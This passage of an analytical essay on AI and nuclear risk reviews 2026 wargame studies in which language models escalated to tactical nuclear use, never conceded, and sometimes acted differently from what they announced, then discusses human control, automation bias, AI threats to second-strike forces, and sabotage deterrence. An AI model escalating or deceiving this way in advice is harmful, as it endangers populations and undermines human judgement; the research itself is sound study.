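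*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, attracted far more attention. In it, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew that it was an accident.

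The table shows how often each model reached each level of escalation in its 14 appearances, counting both sides of the game it played against itself.

| Model | Nuclear signals | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

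At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for games in which both sides made nuclear signals, and press reports sometimes confused the two. All-out war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident raised an already extreme choice to the top of the scale.

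Two other results are more worrying for anyone who wants AI to calm a crisis. No model made a concession, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions of some kind. GPT-5.2 also used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline but in every game with one, which matters because leaders responding to a real nuclear alarm face a deadline too.

The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally took territory from the other, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and gaining enough territory won the game. Payne's results therefore show how these models acted under those rules, and they are weaker evidence of what a model would advise a government that mainly wanted to survive.

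### The same model, three different answers

Later tests show that models' choices depend heavily on the set-up. In Touchent (2026), *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a board game. The rival had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, the instructions said the country's leaders expected to win, and a launch guaranteed victory. Five of the models launched in most runs under every condition. When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese prompt. Telling it to do all its reasoning in English raised the rate from 40% to 93%. A foreign ministry could easily add such an instruction without expecting it to affect the advice.

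*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, written by international-relations experts. The models answered multiple-choice questions about the scenarios roughly 380,000 times. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, but they recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

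GPT-5.2 took part in all three 2026 tests. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its appearances in Payne's games, launched in every English-language run of Touchent's board game, and recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. No single one of these results is a measure of the model's general willingness to use nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, saw a similar change within a single game. Their AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute and repeatedly avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, had blamed escalation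 on the models' training text, which contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about backing down. League and Dawson suspect that the goals set by the game are the cause, but concede that their runs cannot separate the two explanations, which could both be true. Either way, a government that tells its AI adviser to win a crisis should expect more dangerous advice than one that tells it to prevent a war.

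### Are people any more careful?

The closest comparison with human experts is a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which used a crisis between the United States and China and offered no nuclear options. Payne says its models were significantly more aggressive than the national-security experts. Touchent quotes the study's milder wording, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive". The study also found that the responses shifted a good deal when the scenario changed. Jensen and colleagues have no human responses for comparison.

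People also start nuclear wars in games. Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, according to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025). League and Dawson point out that games, unlike real life, strongly bias players towards action. Comparing AI in a game with real leaders, none of whom has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, is therefore biased against the AI. A fair test would give experts and models the same scenarios, rules and time limit.

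### A player is not an adviser

A player's choice takes effect immediately, but a leader can ignore an AI adviser, question it or ask someone else. These experiments also mostly asked how to respond to a rival's moves. In 1983 the question was whether the rival had moved at all, and the right response was to doubt the report and look for more evidence. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their multiple-choice format leaves out requests for more information and private signals to the other side. When they added "none of the above" to a small sample of escalation questions, the models chose it 19% of the time, usually to combine options or attach conditions.

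Some of the findings do apply to advice. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, with the options in a different order each time. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who asked once would not know that asking again might produce a different answer. Repeating the question would reveal the inconsistency, but not which answer was right.

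A large part of an adviser's work is predicting what the rival will do. The models in Payne's games usually did this well, but some of their worst errors came near a deadline. In one game, Claude was far ahead with one turn left. It took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve and predicted a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened strategic nuclear strikes and won. An adviser that is right for weeks and then badly wrong at the decisive moment may be more dangerous than one that leaders never trusted.

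All these tests used models less capable than the best available in late 2026. Newer models may well give steadier advice, but someone would have to test that under deadlines, with different goals and in several languages. *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) argues that no wargame run with language models should influence crisis response without a safety case, a documented argument that outsiders can audit. For now, Matlin would use such games to find faults in AI systems that might influence decisions. This restriction seems right for emergencies, but in peacetime planners could still use simulations to look for possibilities they had missed, because they would have months to check the results.

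### Advice and the authority to launch

Governments' clearest promise about AI and nuclear weapons is to keep AI away from the launch decision. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to Jensen and colleagues, all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have made some commitment of this kind.

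The Biden–Xi statement is not a treaty, and it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the analysis behind it. Britain, France and the United States had gone further in 2022, pledging human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. There is no agreement on what that requires in practice. Compliance would also be very hard to verify, since satellites cannot show whether an officer or a language model wrote the president's briefing.

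In July 2026, Nobel laureates, AI specialists and nuclear experts met for three days at the Vatican and issued the Rome Declaration. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) reports that the declaration called on governments, AI developers and researchers to act now. Kimball told the meeting that keeping a "human in the loop" was necessary but not enough. He wants AI that assists early warning to be physically disconnected from launch systems, and he wants no AI used to select nuclear targets. He has also called for independent audits and regular reports from the nuclear-armed states.

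AI Frontiers replies that governments would never hand over the launch decision to AI. Leaders, especially authoritarian ones, seldom give up power. Militaries want AI for fast-moving conventional war, where they must find thousands of mobile targets, but most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals issued by the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions.

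This is a strong argument about peacetime intentions, but not one to rely on completely. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack killed its leaders, although by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to take part. Payne also cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that automation can make a nuclear threat more credible because it reduces human control. A government that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might find that attractive.

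AI Frontiers argues that leaders would not blindly follow a machine against their own judgement. This argument is even weaker when applied to advice, because a leader who learns of an attack from an AI-assisted briefing and has ten minutes to respond may have no separate judgement.

### Does the human remain in control?

A person can have the legal power to refuse and still almost never use it. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile. Its operators still had to decide whether to fire, but they had about a minute and little basis for disagreeing with the classification. British investigators noted that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and to trust the system.

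The value of a human check depends on how independent it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system produces a convincing false report of an attack once every ten years. If officers compare every report with separate evidence and catch 99% of the false ones, one gets past them about every 1,000 years. If they come to trust the system so much that they check only one report in ten, one gets past them about every 11 years. AI would have to make false reports roughly 90 times rarer to make up for the lost checking.

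AI might eventually help leaders avoid nuclear use in a crisis, but it would be hard to know whether it could. Convincing false alarms are so rare that a system could run for decades without one and still be too dangerous to trust. A long record of correct warnings would also make officers less likely to doubt the next one. Rivera and colleagues raised this concern in 2024, warning that people who depend on an AI adviser may carry out its proposals with so little thought that the adviser is effectively in charge.

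A human who relies on AI analysis can keep real control, but requiring a person to press the button does not ensure it. For real control, some officers would have to examine the original sensor data and reach their own view before seeing the AI's analysis. They would also need to know how the system has failed before and to practise with drills in which it gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Their superiors would have to accept that these officers will sometimes doubt a correct warning. A second AI system could check the first for errors, although two systems trained on similar material may make the same mistake.

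The leader also needs time. A government with a secure second-strike capability can wait to see whether anything explodes instead of launching within minutes of an alarm. If it waits, it must accept that a real attack might destroy its land-based missiles and perhaps its capital, so it needs reliable arrangements for someone else to take command. But whatever the computer reported in 1983, waiting would have shown within about half an hour that the alarm was false.

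## Could advanced AI make nuclear war more likely?

A government can reasonably wait out an alarm only if it expects enough of its weapons to survive an attack. If AI helped a rival find those weapons, block the orders to fire them or shoot them down in flight, the government would feel more pressure to launch early. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence could neutralise a rival's arsenal altogether. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as calling the military advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents" and suggesting that a lead of only months could be enough. According to Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, he thought better sensors would find the weapons and billions of tiny drones would disable them.

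Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think deterrence will probably survive. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, they discussed three ways an attacker might escape retaliation. It could destroy every enemy weapon in what strategists call a splendid first strike, cut leaders off from their forces, or intercept whatever the enemy fired back.

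### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

A missile submarine survives because it is hard to detect. AI could make detection easier by combining signals that mean little separately, such as faint sounds, the small disturbance a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, and surface wakes that satellite radar might pick up. Underwater drones could patrol continuously and add more readings.

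The obstacles to finding submarines are mostly physical. Radar is almost useless underwater, and only low-frequency sound travels far, but the sea distorts it on the way. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles. The ocean is also getting noisier as shipping grows, while submarines are getting quieter. Nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they have collided with each other. Most underwater drones have low endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances, so watching even part of an ocean would take an enormous number of them.

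Navies can also counter detection by jamming sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China mostly keep their submarines near home, where they can protect them with their own sensor networks. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon relays a more drastic suggestion that, if the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies couldn't reach them.

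History is only partly reassuring. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was sometimes good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Even so, according to Winter-Levy, the Americans never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet force at once.

Mobile launchers look more exposed because finding them depends largely on spotting patterns in data. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training software. An attacker only needs to narrow a launcher's location to an area small enough to cover with warheads.

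Suppose a launcher can drive at 60 km/h in any direction, and each warhead destroys launchers within an area of 40 square kilometres. If the attacker last saw the launcher 30 minutes before impact, it could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 30 km, or about 2,800 square kilometres. Covering that area would take about 70 warheads. If AI could follow the launcher until five minutes before impact and redirect the incoming missiles, the circle would shrink to 79 square kilometres and two warheads would be enough.

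The defender can cheaply raise the number again, mostly by means that don't require the attacker's AI. Doubling the launcher's speed quadruples the area it could reach in a given time. Tunnels, dummy launchers and netting over roads all make it harder to follow the right vehicle. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites, though the attacker might take that as the start of a war.

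### Missile defence and command networks

Missile defence would have to stop any missiles that survived. A land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and it can release decoys that imitate a warhead's heat and radar signals. AI could predict trajectories faster, identify more decoys and perhaps help engineers design lighter interceptors. But it would have to learn what the decoys look like from the rival's missile tests, and the rival can hide those tests or stage misleading ones. Decoys are also often much cheaper than interceptors.

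Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases any decoys. But because they circle the Earth, only a few are near any launch site at a given moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that presents AI as more dangerous than Winter-Levy and Lalwani do, estimates that reliably stopping a single North Korean missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors. A large salvo from one area would overwhelm the interceptors within range. Even a defence that stopped 95% of 200 warheads would let ten through.

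A state that lost faith in its missiles could deliver bombs in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Fearon points out that states could smuggle small nuclear devices into a rival's territory in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. This would preserve deterrence but create many more chances for theft or accident.

The other possibility is to block the order to retaliate. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, command centres and radio links. Winter-Levy considers a cyberattack on such a network the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence, and the hardest to assess. Even a few hours of confusion could give an attacker more time to find submarines and launchers.

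Some parts of these systems are almost immune. A nuclear weapon exploding directly above a bunker 700 metres underground would probably not destroy it, so better intelligence about its location would not help an attacker. Engineers can keep launch systems off outside networks and give backup links different software. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. An attacker also can't safely test malicious code on the real network, because the defender might discover it and assume that a nuclear strike was beginning.

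There is some disagreement about how hidden cyberattacks would affect the decision to fight. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems. Fearon thinks this uncertainty could make war slightly less likely, because commanders who don't trust their own equipment will hesitate to start a complicated operation. His argument works only if commanders suspect an intrusion, and a skilled attacker would try to avoid suspicion.

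### The odds of a perfect strike

An attacker would have to destroy all these weapons at nearly the same time. If it has an independent chance p of destroying each of n weapons, its chance of destroying them all is p^n.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | All of 20 | All of 100 | All of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 67% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 96% |

A strike with a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 weapons would leave one intact on average. If that weapon is a submarine, it could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. Small arsenals are much easier to destroy, which gives the states that own them a strong reason to build more weapons.

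The attempts would not be independent, because many failures would share a cause. This can help the attacker. If the only possible failure were a single software fault with a 1% chance of ruining the whole operation, the chance of destroying all 100 weapons would be 99%, not 37%. But in the remaining 1% of cases, all 100 weapons would survive, instead of one or two.

Shared failures also limit what better weapons can achieve. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the defender has invented a decoy that fools the attacker's AI everywhere. If the attacker otherwise has a 99.9% chance of succeeding against each weapon, the decoy risk lowers the chance of complete success from 90% to 81%. Perfect missiles would raise it only to 90%.

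The attacker also couldn't find out its real chances of success. To be 95% confident that an attack on a single weapon fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, engineers would need about 3,000 successful trials in a row (0.999^3000 is about 5%). The attacker can test missiles and practise following submarines, but it can't rehearse the whole attack against a rival using its wartime countermeasures. Fearon doubts that any AI could reliably estimate the chance of success when thousands of uncertain steps have to go right. Edward Geist, of the research organisation RAND, has argued that combining the sensor data may be too hard for any computer, however advanced. Winter-Levy is not sure he would make so strong a claim.

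Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located every Chinese weapon with complete certainty. Most would surely have doubts. Even if a system were good enough to disarm a rival, it might be impossible to prove that to the president. This seems to me the best argument against Aschenbrenner's claim, because it doesn't depend on guessing which technologies superintelligence could invent.

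But a leader might settle for less than perfection. American policy has long included "damage limitation", which means destroying as many enemy weapons as possible so that fewer hit American cities. If a first strike destroyed 95% of 300 warheads and missile defence stopped 80% of the remaining 15, three would get through on average. Many academic strategists don't regard losing three cities as a victory, while supporters of damage limitation see an enormous difference between losing three and losing thirty. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers this combination of a first strike and missile defence more plausible than a perfect version of either.

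The country facing such a strike would try to restore its deterrent, but some ways of doing that are dangerous and could make nuclear war more likely even if they preserve deterrence. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents. Goldstein and Salib expect that some states might let more people order a launch, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless somebody keeps cancelling the launch. If 20 commanders could each launch on their own, and each had a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of doing so wrongly, the yearly chance of a wrongful launch would be about 0.2%. That is close to the nuclear experts' median estimate of the yearly risk of a nuclear catastrophe from all causes.

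### Could research outrun the countermeasures?

The case for deterrence assumes that defenders have time to respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* illustrates the danger of a sudden advance with a hypothetical set in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. If the United States had suddenly acquired modern long-range missiles then, it would have been strongly tempted to strike before Soviet forces became harder to destroy. In reality, missiles improved slowly enough for both sides to adapt. If AI automates military research, weapons might improve too quickly for defenders to do the same.

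*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) uses the American Columbia-class submarine to show how slowly nuclear forces change. Construction of the first one formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. A weakness that AI discovered in the design could therefore last for decades.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept much of this. They expect "windows of vulnerability" whenever AI progress turns into military advantage faster than rivals adapt. But attackers also need time to build new systems. Even the Trump administration's optimistic estimate for Golden Dome was three years, long enough for rivals to add warheads or sabotage the project. Armed forces also take time to test new systems and rewrite their plans, especially when a mistake could lead to the destruction of several of their cities.

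The speed of research therefore matters more for some weapons than for others. Filling an ocean with sensors or putting thousands of interceptors into orbit would take years, and everyone would see it happening. But a state could improve the software that analyzes images from its existing satellites, and no one outside would see a change. Mobile launchers and command networks are probably the most exposed to a sudden technical advance. The cheapest precautions, such as using decoys and isolating launch systems from outside networks, are also the quickest, and governments could take them before anyone builds superintelligence.

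*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* ends with a more moderate forecast than Aschenbrenner's. It concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China, which has its own AI industry and could keep adapting. Nuclear weapons would mainly give states time to develop or acquire AI, and states that could not do so would eventually lose their independence, perhaps through economic decline rather than attack.

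### Fear of a weapon that does not exist yet

A frightened government may not wait to find out who is right. Take the earlier example of two states that dispute territory worth 100, where a war would cost each side 20 and either side could win. State B can fight now, which is worth 30 on average, or keep its half of the territory, worth 50. Now suppose B believes there is a probability q that its rival's AI will soon let the rival take everything. Waiting is then worth 50 × (1 − q), and B does better to attack if

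30 > 50 × (1 − q), which means q > 40%.

This calculation does not include the rival's actual capability, so B would attack at q = 50% even if the AI project were certain to fail.

Nuclear weapons make the attack less attractive. If B would lose 45 from a war instead of 20, it would attack only if it were more than 90% sure that waiting meant losing everything. If the loss were over 50, B would never attack, unless it considered domination by its rival about as bad as nuclear war. Some governments might see it that way, especially if their leaders expected to lose power or their lives.

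Exercises provide limited evidence that beliefs of this kind change decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants recommended a more aggressive American response if they thought advanced AI would give a lasting advantage to whoever had it first. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the states that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. Like the war games discussed earlier, these exercises are weak evidence of how often real leaders would attack.

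The leading state could promise not to use its advantage to destroy anyone, but *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why such a promise is hard to believe. Penalties that would restrain the United States today might seem trivial if AI made it vastly richer and stronger. Its intentions could also change, because new leaders may have taken over by then or because power may change the people who hold it.

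Patell and Guest argue that partial reassurance could still prevent a war. In the example, if B expected to keep 20 instead of nothing after its rival pulled ahead, it would attack only if q were above 67%. Real governments also have other reasons to wait, since they don't know whether a decisive advantage is possible or how long it would last. One proposal is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern the AI's behaviour, though a rival would need a way to check that the instructions were real and still in force.

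### Cotton-Barratt on war during rapid progress

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *AI takeoff and nuclear war* considers what would happen if AI automated scientific research, and military technology began to change much faster. One danger, which he calls fundamental instability, is that there would no longer be any peaceful arrangement that every nuclear-armed state had reason to keep. This could happen if second strikes became impossible, or if one state was about to outmatch the rest and had no way to commit to leaving them alone. The other danger, which he calls failure to navigate, is that a good arrangement exists but leaders don't reach it in time, perhaps because they misread the situation or hold out for better terms.

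Both of Fearon's main obstacles to agreement would get worse. A state that is far enough ahead may be able to break its promises without fear of punishment, and secrets about technology become more valuable when technology changes quickly. A state could prove its strength by demonstrating a new weapon, but this would let its rival study the weapon and respond. The state may therefore keep the weapon hidden, and the rival may then refuse a concession it would have made if it had known about the weapon.

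Leaders would also make unfamiliar decisions under stress. Some might start a war that was good for them but terrible for their country, particularly if AI allowed them to rule without much human support.

Cotton-Barratt thinks failure to navigate is the easier danger to reduce. Researchers could help governments understand the situation before it becomes urgent. States could also make early agreements to share power over AI, not just the wealth it creates, since many governments value control for its own sake. He hopes the AI inspectors and negotiators discussed earlier will help too, but expects the danger to rise before those tools are good enough and before governments trust them. This is a serious problem for the idea that advanced AI should come early to manage nuclear risk, because the years when it arrives might be the most dangerous.

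His argument is theoretical, and he doesn't estimate the chance of war. He does suggest that, from a distance, rapid AI progress might seem as likely to cut the yearly risk tenfold as to raise it tenfold. Those equal odds would still raise the average risk. Starting from the nuclear experts' 0.25% a year, the average of 0.025% and 2.5% is about 1.3%, five times the original.

Cotton-Barratt thinks that a lasting slowdown in AI would help, but that a temporary pause could make the period after it more explosive. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows what rivals can do, and that a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that the race itself leads developers to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends heavily on openness, but states that expect AI to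 decide the balance of power have strong reasons to hide their progress.

### RAND's study of preventive attack

A preventive attack is an attack made now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper for a RAND study, identified the conditions that make such attacks more likely and applied them to three scenarios. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists four main conditions:

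- how far and how fast leaders expect the balance of power to shift
- how well an attack would work
- what it would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

Burdette and Demelash concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. The published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, also repeats their finding that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent a rival from getting one. A plausible reason is that a state with a monopoly may expect to win with bearable losses, while a state that is behind would be attacking a stronger country over a technology that might not work.

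The danger is greatest if leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting reward for being first. It is lower if AI spreads slowly through the economy and armed forces, because a state that is behind can still hope to catch up. The study recommends spreading computing across several hardened data centres, so that an attack that destroyed one or two would not stop the work.

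The study relies on structured political reasoning rather than a statistical record of similar cases, and "low" could cover a wide range of probabilities. Even a 1% chance of nuclear war over the whole race would equal about four years of nuclear risk at the experts' median rate. The study's findings also depend on what leaders come to believe about AI, and those beliefs could change quickly.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried that if advisers convince leaders that advanced AI will transform the world, those leaders might prepare for it, but they might also be encouraged to attack. Cotton-Barratt thinks deliberately keeping leaders uninformed would be a fragile strategy. Advisers could at least explain how uncertain a decisive advantage is. Lalwani wants officials to be careful when they talk about racing to build a wonder weapon.

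### Deterrence by sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, an AI-safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief. Under it, major powers that fear a rival's superintelligence would deter one another from racing to build it by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. The three think the world is already approaching this situation. They hope to make it more stable by having governments spell out how they might escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside those centres.

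Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* divides its forecast into steps, using China as the state that is behind in AI. It gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, the paper gives a 60% chance that it would use sabotage to delay American AI development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. The same figures imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China carries out the sabotage and the United States does not back down, the outcome in which the danger of nuclear war would be greatest.

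RAND's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) criticises the proposal, and a later RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats the objections. Hendrycks and a colleague, Khoja, have replied to their critics, and Delaney combines their replies with some of his own.

For the threat of sabotage to work, each state has to see how close its rival is to superintelligence. The RAND essay expresses doubt that intelligence would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. The reply is that rapid AI progress would probably still take months or years, and that American companies are unlikely to keep Chinese spies out. But a sudden breakthrough could catch China unprepared, and spies can report what a system does now more easily than what it will make possible. Spies who can watch a project may also be able to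 steal from it, and if China can copy American systems, it has less reason to sabotage them.

Deciding when to act is harder still. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and the leading state could add computing power in steps too small for any one of them to seem worth a war. Delaney replies that vague threats can also deter. NATO has not said exactly what a Russian drone would have to do for a member to shoot it down, but Russia still has reason to be careful. This comparison is only partly convincing, because both sides can see a drone cross a border, while two governments might sincerely disagree about whether an AI training run had crossed a dangerous threshold.

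The sabotage could also escalate. Delaney's list of possible actions ranges from cyberattacks and covert damage to data centres, through assassinations and missile strikes, to nuclear explosions high above the United States that would destroy electronics across the continent. Supporters reply that China would start with the mildest actions to show that it was serious and leave time to negotiate. It might also offer to slow its own AI work in return. The RAND essay counters that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If so, small attacks might fail to stop the project, and large ones would be too dangerous to threaten credibly.

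The proposal also conflicts with RAND's advice on data centres. Hardening and dispersing them makes a preventive attack less tempting, but it also weakens the threat of sabotage and could push a determined attacker towards more violent methods. Delaney notes that a supporter of sabotage deterrence should prefer remote data centres with less than maximum cybersecurity, so that a rival could stop the work without killing many people. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favour resilience instead in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to prepare for whatever course AI takes without trying to win the race or restrict it.

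Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that this overlooks the possibility of building trust deliberately. Even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right, their remedy of sabotaging rivals' AI projects doesn't give governments time to decide, which is the main advantage of a secure nuclear force. A government with hidden submarines can wait a day or a month before deciding how to respond to an attack, but one that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival finishes the system, probably on incomplete intelligence. Each month of AI progress leaves it less time to check that intelligence.

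## What if nuclear-armed states are not the first to get advanced AI?

Advanced AI could help manage nuclear weapons only if four conditions hold. Somebody has to build the AI safely. A government with nuclear weapons has to be able to use it, and its rivals have to trust the results. Finally, all of these governments have to prefer a verified limit to whatever advantage they might gain without one. One objection is that the states with nuclear weapons may not be the first to get the AI. This objection has three versions, and different conditions fail in each.

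A company or a country without nuclear weapons might get advanced AI first. It would have no warheads to limit and no warning system to repair, so the AI would not improve nuclear safety until a nuclear-armed government could use it.

If one nuclear-armed state gets advanced AI before the others, it can use the AI straight away. But its rivals have little reason to trust a system they could not have built and may not be able to check. The leading state may also lose interest in arms limits if it expects to be much stronger in a few years.

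If several nuclear-armed states get advanced AI at nearly the same time, each can check the others' claims with its own system, which makes trust less of a problem. The condition most at risk is then safe development, because every state fears losing the lead if it spends a few extra months being careful. Bostrom wrote in his 2014 book that competing teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, replied that they would not share what they learned about making it more capable either. That would slow them all down, so the net effect on safety is unclear.

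### Who has the weapons and who has the AI

The table below lists each state's total warheads in January 2026, as estimated by Kristensen and Korda, and its position in AI. The computing shares cover AI computing capacity added since 2022 and come from *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data and reports by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained system, so anyone with enough chips can run it.

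| State | Warheads | Leading AI developers | Share of AI computing | Access to other countries' models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | Sber, Yandex | No reliable figure | Chinese open-weight models; American services through workarounds |
| United States | 5,042 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | 72% | Chinese open-weight models |
| China | 620 | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI | About 10% | American companies restrict access, but some gets through |
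| France | 370 | Mistral | No separate figure | American and Chinese models |
| United Kingdom | 225 | Google DeepMind (American-owned) | No separate figure | American and Chinese models |
| India | 190 | Sarvam AI | No separate figure | American and Chinese models |
| Pakistan | 170 | None near the frontier | No separate figure | American and Chinese models |
| Israel | 90 | Start-ups, none near the frontier | No separate figure | American and Chinese models |
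| North Korea | 60 | None known | Not known | Open-weight models, if it can run them |

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states share the remaining 18% of computing with the rest of the world. One of them, Russia, has 44% of all nuclear warheads.

In November 2026 Epoch AI compared one of China's largest AI data centres with the largest in the world. It measures computing in H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains as a chip's peak speed divided by that of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, while the SpaceX site in Tennessee, which Anthropic also uses, has about 1.1 million, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

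Horinger therefore has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, although it uses 18% as much power and cost 18% as much to build. The Chinese site needs about two and a half times as much electricity and money for each unit of computing. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI does not expect the gap to close this decade. Huawei's chips are the main cause. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing as Nvidia.

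However, a single site is a poor guide to a whole country. The Institute for Progress, a think-tank in Washington, counts 4.6 million H100-equivalents available to China, including smuggled chips and about a million that Chinese companies rent abroad through cloud services. The institute's study, summarised in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), gives the United States roughly a sixteenfold lead in computing for training AI, but puts the best Chinese models only about six and a half months behind the best American ones.

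The gap in models is much smaller partly because of distillation, or training a model on the output of a stronger one. Beijing rejects American accusations that Chinese developers do this aggressively. If distillation matters as much as the institute thinks, China's position depends partly on American companies continuing to release their best models. A company that kept its strongest system to itself would have a longer lead than the public comparison suggests.

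On this evidence, an American company will probably develop advanced AI first, Chinese developers will follow within months, and the other nuclear-armed states will mostly use what those two countries sell or publish. That outcome combines all three versions of the objection.

### When a company is first

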